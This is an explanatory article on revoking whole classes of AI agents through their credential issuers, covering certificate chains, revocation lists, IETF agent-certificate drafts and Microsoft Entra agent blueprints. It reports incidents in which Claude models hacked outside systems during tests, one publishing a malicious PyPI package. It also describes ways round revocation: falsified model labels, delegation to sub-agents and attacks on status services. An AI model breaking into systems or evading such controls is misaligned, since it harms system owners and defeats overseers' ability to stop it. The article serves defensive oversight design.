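# Revoking Every AI Agent of One Developer, Model or Platform Through Its Credential Issuer

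## How one revocation can disable many agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts on other computer systems and adjusts to the results, often for hours without human intervention. Many of its actions, such as ordering from a shop, moving money through a bank or reading files on a company's servers, depend on a service that someone else runs. That service can first require a credential, which is data that the agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do. A service that checks credentials is called a verifier. Revoking a credential means declaring it invalid before its expiry date. The agent can then no longer act through any verifier that requires that credential and detects that it has been revoked.

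One issuer may supply credentials to many agents, such as all those of one developer or all those on one platform. Rejecting the issuer invalidates every credential that depends on it. Class revocation is any single action that invalidates the credentials of every agent sharing an issuer or a recorded attribute. It is fast because nobody has to find the harmful agents one at a time, but for the same reason it also disables harmless agents in the same class. Their loss of service is called collateral shutdown.

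The technique is much older than AI agents. It comes from the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers, and their rules apply just as well to a program that must identify itself to a bank.

### Keys, signatures and chains

A certificate relies on a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key for exactly that data. The check fails if even one character of the data changes. An agent can use a signature to prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the agent signs it, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key.

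So far the verifier has confirmed that the agent holds a certain key, but not whose agent it is. A certificate provides that information. *RFC 5280* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, defines one as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation or system that signs certificates. It puts the subject's name and public key into a document with a serial number, the CA's own name, and start and end dates, then signs the whole document. Anyone can check the signature and dates, so certificates can safely be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage.

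The verifier needs the CA's public key to check its signature, but no verifier holds the keys of every CA in advance. It starts with the keys of a few CAs that it trusts directly, called roots, and reaches the others through chains of certificates. A root signs a certificate for an intermediate issuer, which signs certificates for agents or for further intermediates. The verifier assembles the agent's certificate and those of the intermediates above it, then checks the signatures in order, starting with the root's.

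### What a verifier checks

Take a short chain of one root, one intermediate issuer and one agent. Before any agent turns up, the verifier has the root's name and public key, which reached it through some channel it has reason to trust. When the agent presents its credentials, the procedure in RFC 5280 starts at the top, with the intermediate's certificate, and makes four checks:

1. The root's public key verifies the signature on the certificate.
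2. The current time falls between the start and end dates.
3. The certificate does not stand revoked.
4. The issuer name on the certificate is the root's name.

The verifier then checks constraints. If an issuer higher up has limited everything below it to a range of names, such as addresses under one domain, the names on the certificate must fall within that range. The intermediate's certificate must also carry a mark that its holder may act as a CA, since otherwise any agent could use its own key to sign certificates for other agents. If all of this passes, the verifier replaces the root's name and public key with the intermediate's and runs the same four checks on the agent's certificate. The verifier rejects the chain as soon as any step fails.

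Suppose the root has revoked the intermediate's certificate. The third check now fails on the first certificate, so the verifier stops before it reaches the agent's certificate. The agent's certificate is still within its dates, its serial number is not on any revocation list, and its signature would still match the intermediate's public key. But the verifier could accept that key only because the root had signed the intermediate's certificate, which is now revoked. Every other certificate the intermediate has signed fails for the same reason, however many there are.

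A root cannot be revoked this way because no CA stands above it. Under RFC 5280, the root's own certificate is also not part of the chain being checked, so the revocation check never runs on it. Verifiers can instead distrust an issuer, whether root or intermediate, by deciding for themselves to stop accepting it. They can do this whether or not anyone above that issuer revokes it. RFC 5280 treats the choice of roots as a matter of policy, and different verifiers may choose differently. If one bank distrusts an issuer, the agents below that issuer stop working at that bank but continue to work everywhere else.

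Revoking a class of agents requires blocking every valid certificate chain for them, because two CAs can each sign a certificate for the same intermediate and key. If only one CA revokes its certificate, a verifier that accepts both roots can still build a valid chain through the other CA's certificate.

Constraints on an intermediate certificate authority limit in advance which agents its revocation can disable. An intermediate with a path-length limit of zero can sign certificates for agents but cannot set up further issuers. An intermediate restricted to names under one platform's domain cannot give working credentials to agents with names elsewhere. With both limits in place, whoever revokes the intermediate has a fair idea of which agents will stop working.

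### One developer, a million agents

A hypothetical developer has 1,000,000 agents in service, running on two versions of its model (v1 and v2) and two platforms (P and Q).

| | Platform P | Platform Q | Both platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version v1 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Version v2 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Both versions | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Every agent has its own certificate. A root has certified one intermediate for the developer, and that intermediate has two issuers below it, one for each model version. Revoking a single agent's certificate disables that agent and leaves the other 999,999 running. Revoking the v1 issuer disables 400,000 agents across both platforms, and revoking the v2 issuer disables 600,000. Revoking the developer's intermediate disables all one million. Revoking an issuer or the intermediate adds one entry to one list, so it takes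 about as much effort as revoking a single agent's certificate. If only one v1 agent had done any harm, revoking the v1 issuer would also disable the 399,999 that had done none.

Now suppose the developer instead has one issuer for each platform. Version v1 no longer has its own issuer, so stopping it means either revoking 400,000 certificates one by one or rejecting both platform issuers, which would also disable 600,000 agents on v2. Four issuers, one for each combination of version and platform, would be more flexible, because two revocations would stop v1 and one would stop the 300,000 agents on v1 and P. One revocation can disable a whole class of agents only if someone created an issuer for that class beforehand, when nobody could know which class would matter. Verifiers could also identify v1 agents by a model label, if each agent's certificate contained one and verifiers read it.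 Issuers for single model versions are conceivable under RFC 5280, but the example does not describe a deployed service.

Being able to revoke a whole version is useful because copies of a model can share a fault. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access to the real internet. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target. In a simulation that recreated elements of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a version has such a tendency, catching one copy is evidence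 about all the others, and revoking only that copy leaves the rest running. This evidence is only suggestive, because each run was a single instance with no coordination between agents, the tests ran without the safeguards of the released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### How a revocation reaches the verifier

The third of the four checks, whether the certificate has been revoked, is the hard one in practice. The verifier can examine the signature and dates on the certificate itself, but it has to learn of a revocation from an outside source, which takes time. Revocation delay is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the moment the last verifier refuses it.

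RFC 5280 defines the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed, dated list of the serial numbers of certificates that a CA has revoked. The CA publishes a new list at regular intervals, and the verifier fetches a recent copy and checks whether it includes the serial number of the certificate presented. A verifier may not learn of a revocation for up to an hour if the CA publishes hourly, or up to a week if it publishes weekly. Revoking a whole class of agents at once keeps the list shorter. To stop all v1 agents individually, their issuer has to add 400,000 serial numbers to its list, while the CA above the issuer can stop them by adding only the serial number of the issuer's own certificate.

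Entries on these lists may carry a reason code. One code, certificate hold, marks a suspension, which means the certificate counts as revoked unless the CA later lifts the hold. If an issuer were put on hold while its agents were investigated, lifting the hold would let the cleared agents go back to work with their existing certificates. But it would also restore every other certificate issued under that issuer, so somebody would first have to revoke the harmful agents one by one. The alternative is reissuance, in which cleared agents get new credentials from an issuer that is still trusted.

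Instead of fetching a list, a verifier can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query a server about a single certificate. According to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), a paper on certificate systems, the server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", where "unknown" means that it has no information about the certificate. Cooper and colleagues expected online checks to cut the delay considerably, but the reduction is limited because a signed answer typically stays valid for a few days, and a verifier can still rely on an old "good" after the certificate has been revoked.

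The web is now abandoning OCSP. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree common rules, voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt, a large free CA, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query shows the CA which website somebody is visiting. With agents, the same query would show the issuer which bank or shop an agent was dealing with, which many companies would not want the issuer to know.

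Browser makers now send lists of revoked certificates to every copy of their software. Google's Chrome receives a hand-picked list each day. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, published in August 2025, that list held about 35,000 of the web's four million revocations, roughly 1%. Mozilla's Firefox receives a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. Updates arrive every 12 hours and use about 300 kB of data a day. The ordinary lists that this record replaces total about 300 MB.

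Even a short list would be enough for class revocation, since each issuer takes up one entry. The difficulty is getting the list to everyone who checks agents' credentials. A browser maker can update all its browsers, but agents are verified by banks, shops and company systems that run different software, and no single supplier reaches them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the same obstacle on the open internet, where nobody can reliably broadcast that a credential is no longer valid unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check it.

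Short-lived certificates avoid the broadcast altogether because they soon expire on their own. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates (just over six days) available to all its subscribers. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, described revocation as unreliable and offered short life as a way to depend on it less. The certificates do not carry the address of a revocation list or an OCSP server, according to ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt.

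An issuer can stop a class of agents on such certificates by no longer renewing them. Verifiers only have to check the expiry date, but this method is slow. If the 400,000 agents on v1 renewed only at expiry, and their expiry times were evenly spread, 200,000 would still have a working certificate 80 hours after the decision. Verifiers can act faster by distrusting the issuer directly. An issuer could also choose a certificate life of one hour, but then its renewal service must hardly ever go down. Reid and colleagues add that frequent reissue is poorly suited to long-running agents.

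### When the status service does not answer

If the verifier gets no response when it sends its query or tries to fetch the list, it can let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Browser engineers call these soft-fail and hard-fail. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), which reviews how websites change hosting companies, notes that most browsers fail open on OCSP.

*No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014), a post on the Chrome engineer Adam Langley's blog, is the classic account of why browsers fail open, accepting a certificate when they can't check its status. Connections can drop without an attack, and hotel networks often block the status server until the guest has logged in. If every browser failed closed, an attacker could take down a large part of the web by disabling one CA's status service. But failing open defeats the purpose of the check,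 and ImperialViolet (2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who uses a stolen certificate must already be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and can usually block the status query too.

This applies only partly to agents. In the web case, the attacker sits between the browser and the network. An agent that presents a certificate to a bank can send the bank requests, but it does not normally control the connection between the bank and the bank's status service. ImperialViolet makes a similar exception for signed software, because someone who emails a malicious program to a victim cannot usually intercept the victim's status queries. Even a check that fails open therefore makes the attack harder. The same should be true for most agents. The protection is weaker against an agent that is good at breaking into systems, because one successful attack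 on the status service would make every verifier that fails open accept the agent's revoked certificate again.

Failing closed can also block agents that nobody has revoked. If the developer's status service goes down and verifiers have no recent answers stored, every verifier that fails closed will reject all 1,000,000 agents, as if the whole class had been revoked. A bank might accept that risk for payments, but a news site might not accept it for page views.

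ImperialViolet also describes a compromise in which the certificate carries a marker requiring its holder to present a recent signed status answer with it. An agent would have to fetch this answer beforehand and would be refused without it. Because answers last for days, an outage of a few hours in the status service would do little damage. But a revoked agent could keep presenting its last good answer until it expired, so revocation could again take days to take effect.

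Delivery can also fail later, inside the verifier's own systems. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) blocked the last step of delivery to half of the gateways that guarded an agent's tools. The receiving servers had acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, but those gateways still admitted 112 of 225 calls under the revoked authority.

### What revocation cannot reach

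Revocation stops only actions for which a verifier requires the credential. The program keeps running, and revocation has no effect on services that require no credential or a different one. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 found a free disposable email provider, used an address there to register an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package. It then got into a security company's database with login details leaked from one of the 15 systems that had installed the package. The model did not have to show a credential identifying it as an agent at either point, so revoking every certificate Anthropic might have issued to its agents would not have prevented either action.

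Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that the technical standards for agent credentials were mature, but that there was no widely trusted issuer and no agent equivalent of Let's Encrypt. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Let's Encrypt has moved away from this kind of work, setting 8 July 2026 as the last day for its client certificates, which programs present when they connect to a server (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

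Many companies already have a crude form of class revocation because their agents share API keys, which are secret strings that admit whoever presents them. Cancelling a shared key stops every agent that uses it, so nobody can revoke one agent alone, and each class consists of whichever programs happened to get the same key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. The commercial products that do issue agent identities use incompatible formats and different roots.

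## Draft internet standards for agent certificates

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation that published RFC 5280. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and the IETF asks readers to cite it only as work in progress. Several authors submitted drafts proposing certificates for AI agents during 2026. Their designs differ in who runs the issuers, which determines which agents a single revocation can stop.

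### One issuer per organisation

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), whose current version dates from 26 August, is the most elaborate proposal. Its root issuer's private key stays in a tamper-resistant device with no network connection. The root signs certificates only for intermediate issuers, which have certificates lasting one to five years. Each organisation that operates agents runs one or more intermediate issuers, which automatically issue certificates to its agents. Agent certificates are valid for one hour by default and 24 hours at most, and agents renew them halfway through that period.

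"Organisation" here means the business that operates the agents, which is often not the developer of the model. Suppose 2,000 companies run the hypothetical developer's 1,000,000 agents, 500 each, and every company has one APKI intermediate. To stop v1 by revoking issuers, the root would have to revoke all 2,000 intermediates. That would also disable the 600,000 agents on v2, along with any agents those companies run on other developers' models. The developer does not appear in this certificate hierarchy unless it operates agents itself. An organisation may have several intermediates, so it could set up one for each model version, but Sharif neither requires nor suggests this.

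APKI records the model family and version in a certificate field called AgentProvenance, along with the software framework and the operating organisation. Sharif's sample certificate lists the model as "claude / opus-4-6". The model name is only a label, because the same intermediate signs the certificate whichever model the agent uses, and no step of the revocation procedure refers to it. An issuer can also leave the field out, since an agent certificate should have all five of APKI's special fields but must have only at least one.

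Sharif sets demanding targets for revocation delay. The root must be able to revoke any intermediate within 60 seconds. Issuers must publish a new revocation list at least every 60 seconds, and their OCSP servers must answer in under a second. When an agent delegates part of its task to sub-agents, each sub-agent's certificate contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its parent's certificate, and the issuer keeps an index of which agent created which. If the issuer revokes a parent, it must also revoke all the descendants, and its OCSP servers must show this within one second. Sharif recommends at most five levels of delegation. If every agent above the last level created ten sub-agents, revoking the top agent would also revoke 111,110 others, whatever models they ran on.

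These are only requirements, and Sharif reports no measurements. The 60-second target for intermediates looks especially difficult, because the root that would have to sign the revocation has no network connection. RFC 5280 lets a CA appoint a separate online system to sign its revocation lists, which would solve the problem, but Sharif does not specify one.

Revocation may also fail when agents deal with other companies. A company that accepts another company's agents downloads a "trust bundle", a file of CA certificates that the other company publishes on its website, and refreshes it at least daily. If the bundle contains an intermediate certificate, the accepting company may treat it as a root and so never check whether it has been revoked. A new bundle might not help, because the company that publishes it is the one whose agents somebody wants to stop. The accepting company would have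 to decide on its own to distrust the intermediate.

Letting the short-lived certificates expire is a slower fallback. Each certificate lasts an hour and agents renew after 30 minutes, so every working certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes left. If an issuer stopped renewing, no agent would stop in the first 30 minutes. With renewals evenly spread, half would have stopped after 45 minutes and all after an hour. This works only if the issuer cooperates, so it would not work against an organisation that wants to keep its agents running.

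### Platforms, kill switches and open sessions

A month earlier, *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) had proposed a lighter design, which adds one extra block of information to X.509, the certificate format specified in RFC 5280. The profile prescribes no tree, and any CA can issue the certificates, so revoking an issuer would stop whichever agents happened to use that CA.

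The added block names the organisation that owns the agent and the platform that manages it, but has no field for the model. Sharif reserves an identifier called "agentModel" near the end but does not define it. The platform name is free text, but the CA must check that an authorised platform made the request on the owner's behalf, which gives the name some backing. A verifier that can read the block could therefore shut out platform P by rejecting every certificate that names it.

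The block can also contain the address of a kill switch. To stop an agent, someone sends that address a signed request with the serial number of the agent's certificate. The platform must halt the agent immediately and should tell the CA to mark the certificate as revoked. The agent can never resume on that certificate, so restarting it after a mistaken shutdown requires a new one.

Unlike revocation, a kill switch halts the program itself, so it might have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package on PyPI. But it works only if the platform complies. Each request stops one agent, so stopping v1 would take 400,000 requests, and the sender would need some other record of which agents ran v1. If the switch's address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked, so an attacker who took down an address shared by many agents could shut them all down.

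Certificates under the profile can last up to 365 days, so expiry offers little protection for long-running agents. Sharif instead asks CAs to update their OCSP responses within 60 seconds of a revocation and verifiers to check them at every interaction.

Checking at every interaction matters because a verifier often examines a certificate only when a connection opens, so an agent whose certificate is revoked afterwards can carry on until the connection closes. *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) addresses this problem. It adds optional certificates to the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), Hood's own proposal for how agents should communicate. When a platform revokes an agent's certificate, it broadcasts a notice to every system that has an open session with that agent. Each system must end the session before it processes another request. Hood's target is 30 seconds from revocation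 to termination.

AGTP uses the usual chain of root, intermediate and agent certificates. The platform that governs the agent signs its certificate, and Hood also invites commercial CAs to issue them. The certificate identifies the owner, the permitted actions, a "governance zone" and one of five archetypes, such as analyst or executor, but not the model. Each broadcast notice identifies one agent and one serial number, so ending the sessions of 400,000 agents would take 400,000 notices. Hood requires class revocation only when somebody steals an issuing key. The platform must then revoke every certificate signed with that key and issue replacements from a new one. The draft has no such rule for a fault in a model.

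### How far the proposals have got

| Design | Current version | Expires | Issuer | Life of an agent's certificate | Model recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APKI | 01, 26 August 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Organisation that operates the agent | 5 minutes to 24 hours | Yes, as an optional label |
| X.509 profile | 03, 31 July 2026 | 26 January 2027 | Any CA | 1 hour to 365 days | No |
| AGTP certificates | 03, 28 June 2026 | 30 December 2026 | Governing platform or commercial CA | 90 days or less recommended | No |

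All three are individual proposals. The IETF's public tracker lists Sharif's profile as an individual draft with no publication stream, and it listed the first version of APKI the same way. Both drafts have "Standards Track" on the cover, but this indicates only the author's intention. Hood submitted the AGTP draft as an independent, informational document, a route that does not lead to an IETF standard.

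The X.509 profile also needs correcting because it gives its added block different identifying numbers in two places. Software built around one number would not recognise the block in certificates made with the other, and the mismatch might go unnoticed because the profile allows software to ignore blocks it does not recognise.

Another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has got further. It was written by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, and it combines existing standards instead of defining a new certificate. By September the IETF's working group on identity for running programs had adopted the draft, which makes it the group's own work in progress but still not a standard.

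This draft is the least suited to stopping all agents that use one version of a model. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a program that calls a language model as a separate service. The program has exactly one identifier, which stays the same if the operator switches from v1 of the model to v2, and the model must never have access to the program's credentials. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent and the running program, and point out that a credential for the program does not establish what the model will do. Kasselman and colleagues do, however, let an issuer examine the agent's software and configuration before every renewal and add further attributes to the credential. The issuer could therefore refuse to renew agents on v2 if it could find out which ones they were.

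No published design seems to give each model version its own issuer. *AI Agent Identity Certificate (AIC) Extension for X.509 v3* (Wei, 2026) ties an agent to a natural person. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes closer, with a certificate that authorises the deployment of a high-risk AI system. The certifier can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident or a change in the model's behaviour, and insurers, regulators and operators would see the suspension or revocation. But the certificate is a licence for the system, and the system's agents do not present it to a bank, so revoking it would not make the bank refuse them.

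Some companies are already issuing certificates to AI agents without waiting for a standard. A March 2026 survey by the security company HID Global, which Sharif cites, found that 16% of enterprises were doing so.

### Which attribute goes at the top

Suppose the hypothetical developer did build issuers around its models. It creates one intermediate for v1 and another for v2, each with one issuer below it for platform P and one for platform Q. To stop v2, the developer revokes the v2 intermediate, which disables 600,000 agents in one step.

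Now suppose the fault is in platform P. Its 500,000 agents sit under two branches, 300,000 under v1 and 200,000 under v2, so stopping them takes two revocations. These appear on two lists, because each version's intermediate keeps its own. A verifier that has the new v1 list but an old v2 list will still admit 200,000 agents from P. If the developer had put platforms above versions, stopping all of P's agents would take one revocation, but stopping all of v2's would take two.

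Two steps are manageable, but a larger tree can require more. With five versions and 20 platforms, a tree with versions on top takes one revocation to stop a version and five to stop a platform. With platforms on top, it takes one to stop a platform and 20 to stop a version. Adding a third attribute with ten values, such as the tool framework, would raise the number of bottom issuers from 100 to 1,000.

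Giving the issuer for v2 on P two parents, one for the version and one for the platform, would make revocation harder, because revoking the v2 parent would leave a valid chain through P. To prevent this, the verifier would have to require every chain to be valid.

The table compares the alternatives for 5 versions and 20 platforms.

| Method | Issuers | Steps to stop one version | Steps to stop one platform | Steps to stop one version on one platform |
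|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with versions above platforms | 105 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| One issuer per combination, with no level above to group them | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Two credentials, both required | 25 | 1 | 1 | No single step |
| Labels that verifiers filter on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods with an issuer for each combination require nothing new of verifiers, because the ordinary chain check is enough. Issuers, however, have to protect and operate about a hundred signing keys. If the fault were in one browser tool used on every platform, no issuer would correspond to that tool.

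Requiring two credentials keeps the number of issuers down, because there is one issuer per version and one per platform instead of one per combination. An agent on v2 and P would present one certificate from the v2 issuer and one from the P issuer. Verifiers have to check two chains and two sources of revocation information, and confirm that both certificates belong to the same agent, for example by requiring the same key in each. Otherwise an agent on v2 could present a certificate borrowed from an agent on v1. Relying on two status services also increases downtime. If each is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, a verifier that fails closed would refuse agents for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8.

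Other designs already have verifiers combine evidence. *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026), another individual draft, would have a verifier accept an agent only if its grant of authority, proof of its key, current session, any required attestation and the verifier's own policy all match. Attestation is signed evidence of which model, tools or software an agent is running. *Beyond DNS* (2025), which describes an index for finding agents, lets clients demand a minimum number of endorsements, such as two independent audits. Such a minimum would undermine class revocation, because an agent with three audits could lose one and still pass. To prevent this, the verifier's rule has to make the version credential mandatory.

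Labels are the most flexible method, since one rule could block v2, platform P or only the agents on both. They also require the most from verifiers, because the revocation lists in RFC 5280 contain serial numbers, not labels. Verifiers would need a new kind of signed list of labels to refuse, which none of the three certificate drafts defines. The labels in APKI are free text, so somebody would also have to ensure that "opus-4-6" and "Opus 4.6" count as the same version.

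A missing label is a bigger problem, because an operator can escape the ban by leaving it out if verifiers admit agents without one. Sharif requires verifiers to refuse an agent whose list of permitted actions is missing or unreadable, but sets no such rule for the model label. RFC 5280 offers the stricter option of marking a field as critical, which requires software that does not recognise the field to reject the whole certificate. Hood marks the owner and the permitted actions as critical. Sharif requires the model label to be non-critical, which lets agents keep working with older software but also lets that software ignore the label.

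An issuer can spare verifiers this work by doing the label filtering itself. It could look up which of its agents run v2 and stop renewing their certificates, and under APKI's default those agents would all be out of service within an hour. In the example with 2,000 companies, however, all 2,000 issuers would have to agree to do the same.

### Whether the model label is true

All of these methods assume somebody knows which model an agent is running. Sharif lists false claims about the model among APKI's ten main threats, giving the example of an operator who claims to run an approved model such as Claude but uses an unapproved or altered one. Sharif rates the likelihood of this threat as moderate and calls self-declared provenance "trivially falsifiable".

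Once verifiers refuse v2, an operator whose business depends on it would have a new reason to falsely relabel its agents as v1. A separate issuer for each version would not remove this problem, because a dishonest operator would apply to the v1 issuer instead, and that issuer would need the same evidence to reject the application.

APKI grades the evidence. The weakest grade is a claim by the operator. The higher grades are a check by the issuing CA, a check by an outside auditor, and evidence from hardware. Verifiers that need high assurance must require at least the CA's check, and Sharif recommends outside auditors for regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

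The CA's check is little protection against a dishonest operator, because in APKI the issuing CA normally belongs to the organisation that operates the agents. In Sharif's sample certificate, for example, CyberSecAI's own CA vouches for an agent that CyberSecAI runs. The check may still catch an employee who deploys the wrong model. The grade is also ambiguous, because it appears in a field that describes how the agent's declared capabilities were verified, while the model's name is in a different field. A CA might therefore test what the agent can do and award the grade without establishing which model it uses.

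Sharif lists several technical checks that a CA or auditor could use:

- **Querying the API:** The checker inspects the interface through which the agent reaches its model. This helps if the answer comes from the model's provider and not from software that the operator controls.
- **Fingerprinting:** The checker puts questions to the model and compares the answers with those expected from the claimed version. A dishonest operator who recognised the test could pass it on to an approved model and use another for real work. Sharif gives no error rates.
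- **Build hashes:** The CA computes a hash of the agent's program and compares it with a registry of known-good programs that the model's provider maintains. If the program calls its model over a network and reads the model's name from a settings file, the hash is the same for v1 and v2.
- **Hardware evidence:** A protected area of the processor signs a report on the code running inside it. Sharif considers this the strongest evidence. But if the model runs elsewhere, a report on the agent's machine does not cover it, and the machine that runs the model would have to supply a report too.

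The last two checks work best when the model and the agent's program run together on one machine. Kasselman and colleagues instead describe the model as a separate service. The model's provider then knows best which version answered, and it could sign a statement identifying that version. Under Sharif's proposal, the provider only maintains the registry.

A provider that runs v2 only on its own servers can also switch it off without revoking any credentials. Labels would be most useful for models that operators download and run themselves, because no provider can switch those off. Labels for these models are also the hardest to check, since no provider sees the calls. Otsuka and colleagues note that even a model card, the usual public description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model is the one described.

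### Agents that change models or use several

An accurate label can also go out of date. Under APKI, an agent must supply fresh evidence at every renewal, so if it switches from v1 to v2 just after renewing, its certificate will normally be wrong for about half an hour, or about 12 hours with a 24-hour certificate. Sharif does not require a new certificate when the model changes. Only changes in the agent's trust score, a number from 0 to 100 that rises and falls with its conduct, trigger early reissuance, and even then the old certificate stays valid until it expires.

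*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is stricter and lists a change of model or of the agent's standing instructions among the reasons to revoke its authority. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an attacker gives an agent new tools without changing its identity credential, and proposes a certificate tied to the agent's capabilities. If a certificate were tied to a model version in the same way, the issuer would have to replace it at every upgrade. That is easy when certificates last an hour, but if they last a year, the issuer would also have to revoke the old one each time, or the agent could go back to using it.

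Many agents use more than one model. An agent might plan with v2 and summarise documents with the cheaper v1, but APKI's label has room for only one family and one version. A ban on v2 would stop the whole agent, including the work v1 does, if the operator had entered v2, and would miss the agent if the operator had entered v1. Listing every model in use would fix this, provided verifiers refused any agent with a banned version on its list. The operator could then remove v2, show that the agent now runs only on v1, and get a new certificate. The work v1 does might stop for only minutes, but the issuer would have to check all such agents at once in that time.

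The restriction holds only if each call to a model also matches the list. The list is set when the issuer signs the certificate, but the program chooses a model for each call. Unless the issuer or the verifier can see those calls, an agent that has removed v2 from its list can start using v2 again until the next check.

An agent can also get around a ban by delegating. Suppose an agent on v2 has created sub-agents that run on v1. If the issuer revokes the v2 agent's certificate, APKI's cascade revokes the sub-agents as well. But if a verifier only filters out v2 labels, nothing is revoked and no cascade starts. The sub-agents' v1 labels pass the filter, so the v2 agent can keep acting through them. To prevent this, the verifier would have to apply its filter to every agent further up the chain. A sub-agent's certificate contains only a hash of its parent's certificate, so the verifier would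 first have to get the parent's certificate from somewhere else.

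## Microsoft's agent identity blueprints

Microsoft already offers a form of class revocation for AI agents. Its Entra ID service signs people and programs in to company systems and keeps a separate directory, called a tenant, for each customer. Entra Agent ID extends the service to AI agents and had left preview by 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Every agent identity is created from a template called an agent identity blueprint. When an administrator disables a blueprint, none of the agents made from it can sign in.

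A blueprint does much the same job as an issuer in the internet drafts, but a single company issues all the tokens, so nobody has to agree on a root or send revocation lists to thousands of verifiers. However, disabling a blueprint affects only services that accept Entra's tokens.

### Credentials on the blueprint, permissions on the agent

A blueprint represents a kind of agent, such as one that answers customers' emails. It holds the credentials its agents use to log in, which can be a secret string, a certificate or a link to another identity system that confirms the identity of the agent's software. Each agent made from the blueprint has an agent identity, an account that holds its permissions, such as the right to read a certain mailbox. Agents can also inherit permissions that an administrator grants once for the whole blueprint. An agent identity has no credentials of its own. Compass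 Security, a Swiss security company, tried to add one in tests in 2026 and failed.

Some blueprints serve a single tenant, but a software company can also publish one for its customers. When a customer adds it, Entra creates a local record, called the blueprint principal, in the customer's tenant. The blueprint principal creates the customer's agents, and Microsoft allows them to receive tokens only in that tenant. The publisher keeps the login credentials. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, whereas an ordinary application has only one.

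In the earlier example of 2,000 companies with 500 agents each, the developer could cover all one million agents with two published blueprints, because each could cover 250 agents in every tenant. Disabling both blueprints would stop all the agents. If every company made its own blueprints instead, there would be at least 4,000, and administrators at all 2,000 companies would have to act to stop every agent.

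### One request from blueprint to resource

Suppose an agent needs to read a mailbox through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. The agent's software first has to get an access token, a short-lived credential that Graph accepts. As Datadog Security Labs and Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describe it, this takes two exchanges with Entra:

1. The software sends Entra the blueprint's identifier and credential, and names the agent identity it wants to use.
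2. Entra checks the credential and returns an exchange token, which is good only for requesting another token.
3. The software sends the exchange token back to Entra with the agent's identifier and names Microsoft Graph as the resource it wants to reach.
4. Entra returns an access token for that agent and that resource.
5. The software presents the access token to Graph, which lets the agent do whatever its permissions allow.

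When an administrator disables the blueprint, Entra refuses the request in the first step, so no agent under the blueprint can get an exchange token. Without one, an agent cannot get an access token, even though its own identity and permissions have not changed. The same applies to agents that work on behalf of a signed-in user, because they also need an exchange token to renew their access, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains.

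The result resembles revoking an intermediate certificate, except that Entra, rather than the verifier, checks for the revocation, and it does so when it issues a token. Graph normally accepts any valid token until it expires.

### Tokens that agents already hold

Simons, who led Microsoft's identity business at the time, wrote in *Surfing the AI Wave* (2025) that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". Microsoft's technical documentation supports a weaker claim. According to Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, a deactivated application immediately stops receiving new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM545894* (2026) gives the same rule for deactivation across all tenants. Both describe applications in general, but a blueprint is a type of application, so its agents' tokens should behave the same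 way.

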